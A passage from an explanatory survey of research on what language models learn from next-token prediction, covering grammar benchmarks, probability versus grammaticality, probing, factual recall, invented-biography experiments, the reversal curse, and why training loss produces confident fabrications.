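| Binding | 53.4 | 57.3 | 62.1 | 73.1 | 77.5 |
| *Wanna* | 64.9 | 61.5 | 75.2 | 92.1 | 43.6 |

Question formation is the clearest failure. Accuracy stayed barely above chance, and ten times more text did not improve it. The hardest questions contain an object relative clause, as in "Will the man who the boy did see leave?" Children also learn these clauses late, but experiments have found that they apply the question rule consistently from about age four and a half. The original GPT-2 probably scored poorly on *wanna* because its training text was mostly written English, where the word is rare.

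Yang and colleagues also removed the sentences that directly demonstrate the correct rules and trained new models. This did not lower the average score at any of the three training-set sizes they tested. At 10 million words, the average was 63.6 without these sentences and 60.3 with them. The researchers conclude that transformers can generalise from indirect evidence.

Results from a five-word n-gram model, also trained without the direct examples, weaken that conclusion for two of the constructions. At 10 million words, it scored 60.7 on questions and 77.4 on *wanna*, compared with 55.7 and 77.7 for the transformer. A model that uses only short word sequences can therefore score well above 50% on these pairs. Islands provide better evidence for the transformer, which scored 68.2 against the n-gram model's 58.3. On binding, the n-gram model scored below chance at every size, while the transformer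 rose from 52.8 to 65.1 as the training text grew from 10 to 50 million words.

It is also unclear whether child-directed text helps. Bazin and colleagues report that two GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words, one on child-directed speech and the other on Wikipedia, both scored 61 on BLiMP. Yang and colleagues state that models trained on their child-oriented text did better than those trained on Wikipedia on binding, questions and *wanna*. Their results table supports this for *wanna*, but the transformers trained on Wikipedia did better on questions at every size.

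They next tried helping a small transformer learn grammar, for example by training it on nested brackets before any English, or by steering its attention with sentence diagrams. These changes improved general grammar scores but had no consistent effect on the four constructions.

Harder questions have two gaps. In "Which article did you file without reading?", "which article" is the object of both "file" and "reading". The second gap depends on the first, so filling the first with "the report" makes the question ungrammatical, as in "Which article did you file the report without reading?" Bazin and colleagues trained a transformer and an LSTM on about 10 million words of child-directed conversation. On such pairs, they report accuracies of 31% for the transformer and 49% for the LSTM. On a related construction with "and" ("Which article did you file and read?"), the transformer scored 69%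 and the LSTM 21%. A score far below 50% means that the model systematically favours the wrong sentence.

A current large model, GPT-5.4, does much better. It scored above 90% on all nine subtypes in Yang and colleagues' benchmark, and above 95% on seven, so such failures are not inevitable for language models. But this is weak evidence about how a child could learn the same rules, because GPT-5.4 trained on vastly more text, probably including linguistics books that discuss these constructions.

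### Is a probable sentence a grammatical one?

All of these results rest on the assumption that probability can reveal knowledge of grammar. Chomsky gave the classic reason for doubt in 1957 with "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", which was very improbable but plainly grammatical. Conversely, GPT-2 gives the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than the grammatical "The moons emerge", presumably because people seldom write about several moons.

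Evelina Leivada and colleagues made this objection in 2024. People can judge a sentence without comparing it to a nearly identical one. They argued that if a model's probabilities captured grammaticality, a threshold should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

The most systematic reply comes from Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* They start from an account of how text arises. A writer has a message m and then expresses it either correctly (g = 1) or with an error (g = 0). The probability of a sentence s adds up all the ways it could have come about:

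P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) × P(g | m) × P(m)

where the sum covers every message and both values of g. To make this manageable, they assume that each message has exactly one correct wording. "Sam gave presents to the children" and "Sam gave the children presents" therefore count as different messages. They also assume that errors are rare, that their rate depends little on the message, and that an ungrammatical sentence usually resembles the correct wording of what the writer meant. Finally, they exclude cases where a sentence looks like a slip in expressing some far more common message.

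Under these assumptions, the probability of a grammatical sentence is close to that of its message. A sentence with one particular error has a probability of about

P(m) × ε / K

where ε is the chance of making an error and K is the number of different errors possible at that point. If ε is 0.01 and K is 10, the error makes the sentence a thousand times less probable. The probabilities below are invented.

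| Message | Correct sentence | Same sentence with one error |
|---|---|---|
| Common | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻¹¹ |
| Rare | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻¹⁵ |

In both rows, the correct sentence is more probable than the incorrect one. But the incorrect sentence for the common message is ten times as probable as the correct sentence for the rare one, so no probability threshold can separate correct sentences from incorrect ones. Comparing the two sentences within a row holds the message constant, so the difference in probability reflects only the error.

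Hu and colleagues derived three predictions from this account:

1. The log-probabilities of the two sentences in a minimal pair should rise and fall together across pairs. The correlation should weaken when the sentences differ more in meaning.
2. The gap in log-probability within a pair should correlate with the gap in people's acceptability ratings, again most strongly when the meanings match.
3. Probability should separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences poorly once they are all mixed together.

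They tested these on about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. The English models were GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, and Llama 3, with 70 billion. The Chinese models had 102 million and 8 billion parameters. They estimated how closely two sentences matched in meaning by using a separate model to turn each sentence into a vector, then measuring the distance between the vectors.

The log-probabilities within pairs were strongly correlated in both languages, and the correlation generally weakened as the distance in meaning grew. Gaps in log-probability also correlated with gaps in people's ratings on a seven-point scale. That correlation weakened with distance in meaning for English, as predicted, but showed no clear pattern for Chinese, where the test had only 213 pairs.

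For the mixed sentences, they measured how often a randomly chosen grammatical sentence scored higher than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one. Random scoring would give 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1. They tried five ways of scoring, including some that adjust for sentence length and word frequency, and none exceeded 0.75. On ordinary minimal pairs, accuracy was about 80%.

The three results do not support the account equally. The correlation within pairs would probably appear even in a model with no grammar, because almost any model, including a table of word pairs, will give similar probabilities to two sentences that differ by one word. The critics also found poor separation, but Hu and colleagues show that this is not evidence against a model's knowledge of grammar, because a model with perfect knowledge would also give some errors a higher probability than some correct sentences.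 Evidence that a model knows the grammar still has to come from well-matched pairs and from the agreement with human ratings.

The two sentences in a pair also have to be well matched, or the result may not reflect grammar. Hu and colleagues compare "Cordelia went to the store herself" with "He went to the store herself". A model might give the ungrammatical sentence a higher probability simply because "he" is much more common than "Cordelia". They argue that asking a chatbot whether a sentence is grammatical doesn't solve this problem, because the answer also depends on whether the model has learnt what the word "grammatical" means.

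### Looking inside the network

A language model could produce good probabilities for several reasons, so researchers also look for grammatical information in the vectors it computes along the way. They run the model on sentences with known grammatical labels, record the vector for each word, and train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the labels from the vectors. This training does not change the language model.

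In *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (2019), John Hewitt and Christopher Manning looked for whole sentence diagrams in models' word vectors. In a diagram of "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", "keys" connects directly to "are", although three words separate them. "Cabinet" is next to "are" in the sentence but connects to it only through "keys". They looked for a single linear transformation that would make the distance between two words' vectors match the number of steps between the words in the diagram. This worked well for BERT and much less well for baselines without a trained network.

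A probe's high accuracy shows that the information is available in the vectors, but a powerful enough probe may have learnt the task on its own. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Percy Liang checked for this by giving each word in the vocabulary a random label and training the same kind of probe to predict it. If the probe predicts the random labels as accurately as the real ones, its accuracy on the real ones is weak evidence about the language model.

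Even a probe that passes this check doesn't show that the network uses the information. To find that out, researchers have to change the network's internal state and see whether its predictions change. In 2019, Yair Lakretz and colleagues did this with an LSTM trained on next-word prediction. Switching off one of its 1,300 units greatly reduced accuracy on long-distance agreement with singular subjects, and switching off another did the same for plural subjects. This is stronger evidence than a probe can give, but it concerns one rule in one small network.

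### Grammar or its statistical traces?

Researchers who think that models learn grammar point out that models succeed where familiar word sequences help little, as in nonsense sentences or sentences with distracting nouns between subject and verb. They also cite internal units that track whether a subject is singular or plural. Sceptics reply that the successes are mostly in common constructions, and that models trained on only as much text as a child encounters fail on the constructions that led linguists to propose innate grammar.

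Both sides of the debate over innate grammar can cite the benchmark of Yang and colleagues. Yang's team argues that models' above-chance scores, achieved without direct examples of the rules, challenge the claim that such rules can be learnt only with innate grammar. The team accepts that children learn more efficiently. Bazin and colleagues compare similar scores with human performance and conclude that language models have not refuted Chomsky's argument. They add that the models have not proved it either, because a different learner without built-in grammar might succeed where current networks fail.

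The disagreement is partly about standards. Above-chance accuracy shows that the text contains usable evidence, provided an n-gram model can't match it. Showing that a model learns as a child does would require similar accuracy from similar experience, which nobody has shown. The evidence that models have learnt more than word sequences also varies by construction. It is good for agreement, but there is almost none for question formation at this scale.

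Chomsky has argued that we can learn nothing about human language from language models, because they would learn an "impossible" language, one that no human could acquire, as easily as a real one. *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024) tested that premise by training small GPT-2 models on altered versions of the BabyLM corpus. Some versions shuffled the words of each sentence, and others reversed part of it. In another, the marker for a verb's number came exactly four words after the verb, a counting rule that no known human language uses.

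The models learned ordinary English more efficiently than the altered versions, and the difference was largest for the heavily shuffled ones. Some of the shuffles followed a fixed rule that depended only on sentence length, so a program given the rule could recover the original text. Text shuffled this way contains as much information as the original, so its higher loss reflects what is hard for the network to learn. But shuffling also moves related words apart, which would handicap any learner that relies on nearby words. The difference was much smaller for the counting rule, which leaves most of the word order intact.

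*Anything Goes?* (2025) extended the test to 12 languages. GPT-2 models usually had a lower loss on a real language than on its impossible versions, but some impossible versions of one language were easier to predict than other real languages. The models also did no better on word orders found in human languages than on orders found in none, as long as words that belong together stayed together.

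## Testing what the model has learnt about facts

Grammar alone can't supply a birthplace, just as it couldn't fill the earlier blank about Australia's capital. If grammar leaves 800 equally likely cities for "James Frida Zhu was born in ___", the loss on the label "Shanghai" is ln 800, or 6.68 nats. The loss falls below that only if the model has stored the link between this name and this city. A sentence that states a fact is therefore also an exercise in recalling it, and researchers can test a trained model by checking how it fills the blank.

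### The fill-in test

Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues built LAMA, the best-known test of this kind, from existing collections of facts (*Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, 2019). Each fact has a subject, a relation and an object, such as Dante, "born in" and Florence. For the facts in the table below, they wrote one sentence template per relation. A program inserted the subject and hid the object, and each model, with no further training, ranked about 21,000 single tokens for the blank. The table gives the percentage of facts for which the right token came first.

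| Kind of fact | Number of facts | BERT-large | Same answer every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | 2,937 | 16.1 | 4.6 |
| Date of birth | 1,825 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| One-to-one, such as capitals | 937 | 74.5 | 1.8 |
| Many subjects share an object, such as native languages | 20,006 | 34.2 | 23.9 |
| Many-to-many, such as diplomatic relations | 13,096 | 24.3 | 22.0 |

Petroni and colleagues stressed that BERT came close to a conventional fact-extraction system, even though that system worked from Wikipedia sentences known to contain the facts. Over the 41 relations in the last three rows, BERT scored 32.3% and the conventional system 33.8%. These scores call for some caution, because a program that gave the best single fixed answer for each relation (last column) would score almost as well as BERT on many-to-many relations. The clearest evidence of stored links comes from the one-to-one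 relations, where a fixed answer is almost useless, but that row covers only two relations.

The score also depends on the wording of the template. Petroni and colleagues found that other templates worked better or worse for some relations, and concluded that LAMA gives a lower bound on what a model has stored. *How to Query Language Models?* (2021) reports that later researchers raised BERT's scores considerably by trying a variety of prompts. Models sometimes answer wrongly even when they have stored the fact, so a wrong answer is weak evidence that the fact is missing.

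Names cause an error in the opposite direction. A model can predict from Francesco Bartolomeo Conti's name that he was born in Italy, even if he never appeared in its training text. BERT gave almost equal probabilities to Rome and to Florence, where he was born. Other researchers therefore made a harder version of LAMA, described in *K-Adapter* (2020), that leaves out questions that are easy to answer from names alone. *CoLAKE* (2020) reports that BERT's score on this version fell from 11.4 to 5.7 for the questions about births and deaths, and from 32.5 to 23.3 for the larger set of relations. Because correct guesses raise the score, a LAMA score isn't a strict lower bound on the facts a model has learnt.

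*How Context Affects Language Models' Factual Predictions* (2020) notes that Nora Kassner and Hinrich Schütze added negated statements to the test. They found that models like BERT largely failed to distinguish "Birds can ___" from "Birds cannot ___", and tended to complete both with "fly". This is unsurprising given the training objective, because the two contexts differ by one word and people seldom write sentences denying what everybody knows. The model therefore had few training pairs to teach it the difference.

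LAMA also can't show how a model learnt an answer, because its facts come from Wikipedia, which was part of BERT's training text. Petroni and colleagues acknowledge that BERT may simply have learnt which names tend to occur together. To find out how training stores a fact, researchers need to control every sentence in which the fact appears.

### Six facts each about invented people

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, used invented people to get that control, adapting a method Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li introduced in 2023. Each person has a unique name and six randomly chosen attributes, so no attribute can be worked out from the name or the other five. A program writes a biography by picking one of several sentence templates for each attribute ("James Frida Zhu is a native of Shanghai") and putting the six sentences in random order.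 The main experiments used about 64,000 people and a next-token transformer with 44 million parameters, not counting its word vectors.

They measured knowledge by the loss on the attributes alone. Each sentence gives the name and the type of attribute before the attribute itself, so a model that has stored everything could bring this loss to zero. For every person, they kept 5 of the 25 templates for each attribute out of training and tested the model only on those, so reciting a memorised sentence did not help.

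A model that knows which values are possible, but nothing about any individual, can do no better than spread its probability evenly over them. Its loss is the logarithm of the number of values:

| Attribute | Possible values | Lowest loss without individual knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Date of birth | about 74,000 | 11.2 |
| Birthplace | 800 | 6.7 |
| Current city | 800 | 6.7 |
| Company | 500 | 6.2 |
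| University | 200 | 5.3 |
| Degree subject | 100 | 4.6 |

Zucchet and colleagues call the average, about 6.8 nats, the "no knowledge" baseline. A model with a lower loss must have stored something about particular people.

Training went through three phases. Very early, the model learned which values go with which kind of sentence, and its loss fell to the baseline. The loss then stayed there for a long time, while the model could name almost nobody's attributes. Finally, the loss began to fall again as the model linked names to attributes. The same pattern appeared with other learning rates and batch sizes, in transformers with up to 400 million parameters, and in a recurrent network.

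The length of the plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people. This may be because a single biography isn't enough to establish whether "Shanghai" is linked to James Frida Zhu or appeared by chance, and with more people, it takes longer for the same person to appear again in training.

The network was also changing during the plateau, although the loss did not show it. Earlier research had worked out roughly how a trained transformer recalls a fact:

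1. Attention in the first layer gathers the parts of the name at its last token.
2. The layers that process each position separately act as a lookup table and add what is stored about that name.
3. Attention in a late layer carries the relevant item to the position where the model predicts the attribute.

Until the last of these steps works, the correction that follows a wrongly predicted birthplace is spread over irrelevant words and hardly reaches the person's name, so the model stores little about where that person was born.

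Zucchet and colleagues tested this explanation by using one model's attention in another. They trained a reference model and saved copies of it along the way. Then they restarted training from the same initial parameters, but forced the new model to use the attention weights of a saved copy. The new model generally learned faster with later copies, and with weights from after the plateau it had no plateau. Copies from the first 1,000 steps were worse than an untrained network. At that stage the model attended mostly to phrases such as "native of", which indicate the type of attribute, and too little to the names.

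The transplant is stronger evidence than a match between two curves, because it changes the supposed cause and removes the effect. It doesn't rule out the statistical explanation, though. A new model with ready-made attention still has to learn every fact from the biographies, but it may need fewer biographies to learn that attributes belong to names.

In those experiments everyone appeared equally often, unlike in real text. The researchers therefore also drew the i-th person with a probability proportional to i^−α. At α = 0 everyone is equally common, while at α = 0.7 the most common person appears about 630 times as often as the 10,000th. The plateau was shortest with α between 0.6 and 0.8, whatever the size of the population. Seeing a few people often seems to be enough for the model to build the recall mechanism, which then works for everybody else. But after the plateau, an uneven mix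 slows learning, because most of the remaining facts concern people who seldom appear.

This suggested starting with a subset of people and adding the rest later. With 128,000 people and 16,000 training steps, a model trained this way recalled 94.9% of the attributes. To check that the gain didn't come merely from having fewer people to learn, the researchers trained another model on only 83,000 people throughout. It recalled 97.7% of their attributes, which is 63.3% of the attributes for all 128,000 people.

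### Confident answers about strangers

Zucchet and colleagues also tested the model on 16,000 people who appeared in none of its training text. The best response to an unfamiliar name is the baseline, which gives all 800 cities the same probability. The model did this during the plateau. Once it began to learn about the people in its training text, its loss on the unfamiliar people rose above the baseline, which means it had started to give wrong cities too much probability.

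Suppose the model gives one of 800 cities a probability of 0.5 and divides the rest evenly among the other 799. The city it favours will nearly always be wrong, so the label will have a probability of about 0.0006. The loss is then 7.4, compared with 6.7 if the model had given all 800 cities equal probability.

The model thus began to make confident errors about strangers at the same time as it began to answer correctly about known people. Both probably come from the same mechanism, because a lookup based on similarity will return something for a name close to a stored one. Training did not correct the errors, since no training pair contained the strangers' names. The model was on average less confident about strangers than about people it had learnt, so its probabilities are a partial guide to when it is fabricating. Theorists have derived lower bounds on how often a model must make such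 errors, but this experiment shows only when they begin.

The misplaced confidence also makes it harder to add knowledge later. When the researchers fine-tuned the trained model on new people, its performance on the old ones collapsed within the first few hundred steps, before it had learnt much about the new ones. Performance fell further when there were more new people. Mixing old biographies into the new training text helped the model recover but did not prevent the initial drop. Some old facts survived even where the average loss had returned almost to the baseline.

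The attention weights hardly changed during the collapse, so the recall mechanism was probably intact. The main effects also appeared in a tiny network that had no attention and only mapped random keys to values. This suggests that new entries overwrite old ones in the layers that act as the lookup table.

Fine-tuning on familiar names was much safer. In one run, each of 8,000 "celebrities" had appeared in training eight times as often as each of 120,000 other people, and the model recalled only about half of the other people's attributes. Further training on those people raised recall to nearly 70%, without a rapid collapse. The danger therefore seems to come more from unfamiliar names than from additional training. This danger may explain why developers rarely use fine-tuning to teach a model new facts.

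### Facts slipped into a real training run

A network trained only on biographies is very different from a general language model. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) studied general models in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* They resumed pretraining saved copies of the first OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, on the original data. They added invented passages to some of the batches, such as an account of the fortieth government of Mars under a statesman named Zorgon.

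Of the 120 passages, the model trained on 40 once, on 40 ten times in identical form, and on 40 ten times in different wordings, with 100 training steps between exposures. For each passage, 15 unfinished sentences tested recall. Five came word for word from the passage, five were paraphrases, and five required combining several of its statements. The score was the log-probability that the model gave to the missing words.

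The score rose sharply after each exposure, then declined slowly until the next one. A fact became established when the rises added up faster than the declines. The rise was largest for sentences copied from the passage, smaller for paraphrases, and smallest for the sentences that combined statements. It was also larger in the 7-billion-parameter model than in the smaller one.

More surprisingly, copies that had trained on 1.5 trillion tokens gained no more from an exposure than copies that had trained on about 170 billion. The learning rate falls during pretraining, which could have hidden an improvement, but the result was the same when the researchers held it constant. They conclude that long training helps mainly because it exposes the model to more facts more often, rather than making it better at absorbing them.

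Zucchet and colleagues found what looks like the opposite. When they repeatedly switched their model to new groups of people, it learned later groups more easily than earlier ones. The two results may describe different stages of training. A model trained on 170 billion tokens of ordinary text has probably already built its recall mechanism, so any resulting gain in learning speed would have come before the first measurement by Chang and colleagues.

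They also measured how quickly the gains fade. If R is the share of the total gain still present t steps after the peak that follows the last exposure, their results fit the line

R(t₂) = R(t₁) − a log₁₀(t₂/t₁)

so each tenfold increase in time removes the same share, a. For verbatim recall of repeated passages, in the 7-billion-parameter copy that had trained on 500 billion tokens, a was 0.25. The fitted line leaves about 60% of the gain after 100 steps, 35% after 1,000, and nothing after some 25,000 steps, or 105 billion tokens. The last figure is an extrapolation, because measurement stopped after about 1,500 steps.

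Repeating identical text produced bigger rises than varying the wording, even on the paraphrased test sentences, but the model also forgot faster. By the end, it was at a similar level after either treatment. Chang and colleagues see this as a reason to remove duplicates from training text, but not all the results support this. In the copies that had trained longest, gains on paraphrased sentences faded equally fast after both treatments, and gains on the combining sentences faded faster after varied wording.

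Smaller batches also made forgetting faster. With 128 sequences per step instead of 2,048, the point of complete loss in the example above came after 2.8 billion tokens instead of 105 billion. Most of that difference is because each step covers a sixteenth as many tokens. The number of steps fell only from about 25,000 to about 11,000.

### Frequency, wording and space

If gains fade completely after some interval, they will never accumulate for a fact that appears less often than that. Chang and colleagues call the longest interval at which gains can still accumulate the learnability threshold, and suggest that it explains why language models do badly on rarely mentioned facts. At one appearance per 105 billion tokens, a fact would appear about 56 times in a corpus the size of Olmo 3's and still produce no lasting gain. They present the threshold as a hypothesis and expect it to vary with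 the kind of fact and with factors such as how many related facts the text contains.

Models recall frequent facts more accurately, but the reason is less well established. Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues reported in 2022 that large models answer questions more accurately when more of their pretraining documents mention the subject together with the answer. The evidence from LAMA is weaker, because a model that merely guessed common answers would show the same pattern. Petroni and colleagues found that BERT did better on facts whose object was common in its training text, but not on those whose subject was common. A fact's own frequency isn't all that matters, since in the tests with invented biographies, frequent facts about some people helped the model start learning about others.

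The number of different wordings matters too. Allen-Zhu and Li found in 2023 that a model could memorise biographies and still fail to answer questions about them if its training data contained only one text about each person. This can happen because the model can use any context before the label to predict it. If the birthplace always follows the date of birth, the model can learn to predict "Shanghai" from "March 16, 2042" without linking it to the name. It then fails on a question that gives only the name. When the sentence order varies between texts about the same person, the name is the only reliable cue.

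In 2025, Zucchet and colleagues tested sentence order and wording separately. Shuffling the sentences was crucial, and the model also needed some variety in the templates. It is less clear how much rewording matters for a large model already trained on hundreds of billions of tokens. In the OLMo experiment, training on identical copies worked about as well as training on paraphrases, even when the test sentences were reworded.

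In a 2024 paper, Allen-Zhu and Li also estimated that a model can store at most about two bits of knowledge per parameter, for facts that appear often enough in training. The six attributes of one invented person come to 58.7 bits, not counting the name. At two bits per parameter, the network with 44 million parameters could store the attributes of about 1.5 million people, and a model with 7 billion parameters could store those of about 240 million.

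By that estimate, the 64,000 people in the main biography experiments would take up only about 4% of the network's capacity. The network still needed many exposures to learn them (16,000 steps with 128 biographies each gives 32 per person), and training on new people still damaged its knowledge of the old ones. A storage limit is therefore a poor guide to what a model will have learnt by the end of training, because how often facts appear, and in what order, can matter long before the parameters are full.

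### Why the reverse question fails

In all these experiments, the test put the name before the attribute, as the training text did. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested the opposite order in *The Reversal Curse*. They fine-tuned language models on sentences about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". They then gave a model the description and asked for the name. According to the summary in *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), the right name was no more likely than a random one.

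The failure looks strange for a system that can discuss films, but it follows from the training pairs. Treat the name and the title as one token each:

| Objective | Input | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token | (start of text) | Daphne Barrington |
| Next-token | Daphne Barrington is the director of | A Journey Through Time |
| Masked-token | ■ is the director of A Journey Through Time | Daphne Barrington |

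To answer a question about who directed the film, a model must predict the name with the title in the context. Next-token prediction makes no such pair from this sentence, because the name is a label only at a point where the title hasn't appeared yet. Raising the probability of the title after the name leaves the probability of the name after the title roughly unchanged. Hanlin Zhu and colleagues proved a version of this in 2024 for a simplified one-layer transformer. As Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026) describe it in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, training strengthens the connection from A to B but not the one from B to A, and the reverse answer never becomes more probable than a random guess.

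Masked-token prediction does make the missing pair, so it ought to help, and an early comparison supported this. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80% accuracy on one reversal task for GLM, a model pretrained to fill in blanks, and 0% for Llama, a next-token model. Changing the fine-tuning objective then raised Llama's accuracy by about 70 percentage points.

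Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, tested whether the label makes the difference. They compared masked-token prediction with a mixed method for next-token models, which puts a masked copy of the sentence before the original and scores only the original. For the sentence above, the text would be "■ is the director of A Journey Through Time", then a separator, then the full sentence. The title is therefore already in context when the model predicts the name in the full sentence. Models trained with plain next-token prediction scored near zero on reversed questions in every dataset.

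| Dataset | Masked-token | Mixed | Either, with the name never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract symbols | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Comparisons of nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

In the runs in the last column, the program still hid other parts of the sentence but never the name, and reversal failed completely. Another test, in the ordinary direction, found that when the masking program never hid the last item of a sentence, the masked model could not supply it afterwards, even though the item had been visible in every training input. A model can use tokens as context for predicting other tokens without learning to produce the context itself.

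The columns for the two methods can't be compared fairly, because on the two language datasets the masked model was BERT, with 340 million parameters, and the mixed method used Google's Gemma 3, with 4 billion. The training text also contained many other facts stated in both directions, to teach the models that the relations can be reversed, so the scores may overstate what masking achieves with ordinary text.

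Coda-Forno and colleagues also looked at whether the successful models had one representation of each fact or two. The models' internal representations of a fact and its reverse were far apart, and a simple classifier could not reliably tell true reversals from pairs of different facts. They think the models store the two directions as separate entries, but they did not rule out a more complicated link that their classifier would miss.

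There is still a gap in the explanation by labels. Masking teaches a model to recover A from "■ is B", but the reversed question has the form "B is ■", with the blank on the other side. Jeon and colleagues analysed how learning carries over from one form to the other in a one-layer masked diffusion model. The support that token B at position j gives to answer A at the masked position i is

αᵢⱼ × Y(A, B)

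where Y(A, B) is the stored strength of the link from B to A, and αᵢⱼ is the attention that position i pays to position j. With some ways of encoding word order, position affects only the attention. Training on "■ is B" then raises a Y that "B is ■" can use as well, provided the model also attends to B from the other side.

To test this, one-layer models were trained on pairs of letters that always appeared in the same order. On reversed pairs in sequences of ten tokens, the next-token model scored 0% and the masked diffusion model 43.1%. Masking is only part of the remedy, because the diffusion model's score also depended on how it encoded word order. When only that encoding was changed, the model scored 11.5% with a method that marks each absolute position and 99.8% with one that leaves a token's content untouched and only adjusts attention by distance.

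When they fine-tuned LLaDA, the diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, on one direction only, the probability of the correct reverse answer also rose, though it stayed below the forward probability. Their theory covers how a model reuses a stored link, but not how it learns when reversal is valid. For example, "Alice's child is Bob" supports "Bob's parent is Alice" but not "Bob's child is Alice". The masked and mixed models of Coda-Forno and colleagues avoided such invalid reversals in the two datasets where the researchers checked for them.

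Developers who want to keep next-token prediction can change the text instead. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on each text twice, once as written and once with the word order reversed but names left intact. The reversed copies supply the missing training pairs, and they greatly improved performance on reversal tasks for the same amount of computation. The paper also explains why trillions of ordinary tokens don't solve the problem. Writers will have stated the few very common facts in both orders many times, but most facts are rare and may appear in only one order.

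The failure occurs only when the model has to recall the fact from its parameters. If the prompt contains the sentence about Daphne Barrington, a strong model can usually name the film's director.

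## Why the loss does not prefer truth to fabrication

A model must give every possible next token a probability, even when it has not stored the relevant fact. The loss, −ln q(label), depends only on the probability the model gave to the token that appeared in the text, not on whether the resulting sentence is true. The consequences differ between facts that most writers get wrong and facts that the model has no way of knowing.

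### A misconception that most writers share

Suppose 80% of the texts that finish a certain sentence state a popular misconception and 20% state the truth. If the model gives the misconception a probability of q and the truth the rest, its average loss is

−0.8 ln q − 0.2 ln(1 − q)

| Probability of the misconception | Probability of the truth | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
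| 0.01 | 0.99 | 3.69 |

The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the texts. Suppose 80% of the texts repeat a misconception and 20% state the truth. Compared with a model that matches those frequencies, one that gives the truth 99% and the misconception 1% has a loss 1.60 nats lower on each true text but 4.38 nats higher on each text with the misconception, and there are four times as many of those. Training therefore pushes the misconception's probability back towards 80%.

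The share may vary with the context. If encyclopaedias always state the truth and forum posts always state the misconception, a model that can tell them apart can reduce the loss to zero by completing each text as its source would. The loss therefore rewards learning which sources are accurate, but it equally rewards repeating the error whenever the context looks like a forum post.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, class such copied errors as "garbage in, garbage out" and do not analyse them formally, because it is obvious how they arise. Their main argument is that a model would fabricate even if its training text contained no errors.

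### A birthday that the model cannot know

Suppose a model meets texts about people whose birthdays appear nowhere in its training data. In 99% of these texts the writer gives the correct date, and in 1% the writer says "I don't know". The model has no reason to favour any date, so it does best to treat all 365 alike. If it gives "I don't know" a probability of a, its average loss is

−0.01 ln a − 0.99 ln((1 − a)/365)

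| Probability of "I don't know" | Average loss | How often the model names a wrong date |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.90 | 98.7% |
| 50% | 6.53 | 49.9% |
| 90% | 8.12 | 10.0% |

The model with the lowest loss declines to give a date as rarely as the writers of its training text did, though they knew the dates they gave. When the model doesn't know a date, it still outputs one just as often, and that date is nearly always wrong.

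This model gives each date a probability of only 0.27%, yet a program that samples from it produces an unhedged sentence such as "She was born on 7 March". People who know a birthday state it without hedging, so the form of the sentence is easy to predict even though the date is not. The assertive wording reflects how people write about birthdays and doesn't indicate how probable the date is.

Always picking the most probable token wouldn't solve the problem either. "I don't know" is the most probable complete answer, nearly four times as probable as any single date. But if dates begin with the month, the first token is "March" with a probability of about 8.4%, compared with 1% for "I". The program therefore starts with a month and goes on to give a date.

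In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a chatbot, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Post-training had already changed this model, so its answers don't reflect next-token prediction alone, but the variation suggests that no single date had a high probability.

The earlier paper *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) explains the problem as a conflict between prediction, which pretraining optimises, and generation, which people then use the model for. Its example is a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. People write such sentences, so a good predictor should give them a fair probability, and a phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" is useful. But if the model generates the sentence and fills in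 a name, a restaurant and a day, the result is almost certainly false.

### From judging statements to producing them

Kalai and colleagues (2025) generalize the argument by comparing generation with an easier task, telling valid statements from errors. They divide all plausible statements into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors, and assume that the training text contains only valid ones. They then imagine a test where half the statements come from the same source as the training text and half are errors picked at random.

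A base model can take this test without further training. The program simply calls a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. If err is how often the model generates errors and err_c is how often this classifier is wrong, then

err ≥ 2 × err_c − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between how often the model generates statements that the classifier accepts and how often such statements occur in the source.

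The inequality follows in three steps:

1. The classifier can reject valid statements or accept errors. Each kind makes up half of the test, so twice its error rate is the share of valid text it rejects plus the share of errors it accepts.
2. The model gives every accepted error a probability above 1/|E|. The share of errors accepted is therefore no greater than the probability that the model generates one of them.
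3. Apart from a discrepancy of at most δ, the model generates rejected statements as often as they occur in the source. Some of these may be valid, but each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so together they account for at most |V|/|E|. The rest are errors.

In the talk *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala summarizes the paper by saying that a model will fabricate if it can't distinguish valid statements from invalid ones.

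In the birthday case, V contains the right date and "I don't know", while E contains the 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364, or 0.275%. Both models below give every date a lower probability than that, so the classifier rejects all the dates, including the right one, which makes up 99% of the valid text.

| | Abstains 1% of the time | Abstains 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Twice the classification error | 99.0% | 99.0% |
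| Subtract \|V\|/\|E\| (2/364) | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Subtract δ | 0 | 89.0% |
| Lower bound on errors | 98.5% | 9.5% |
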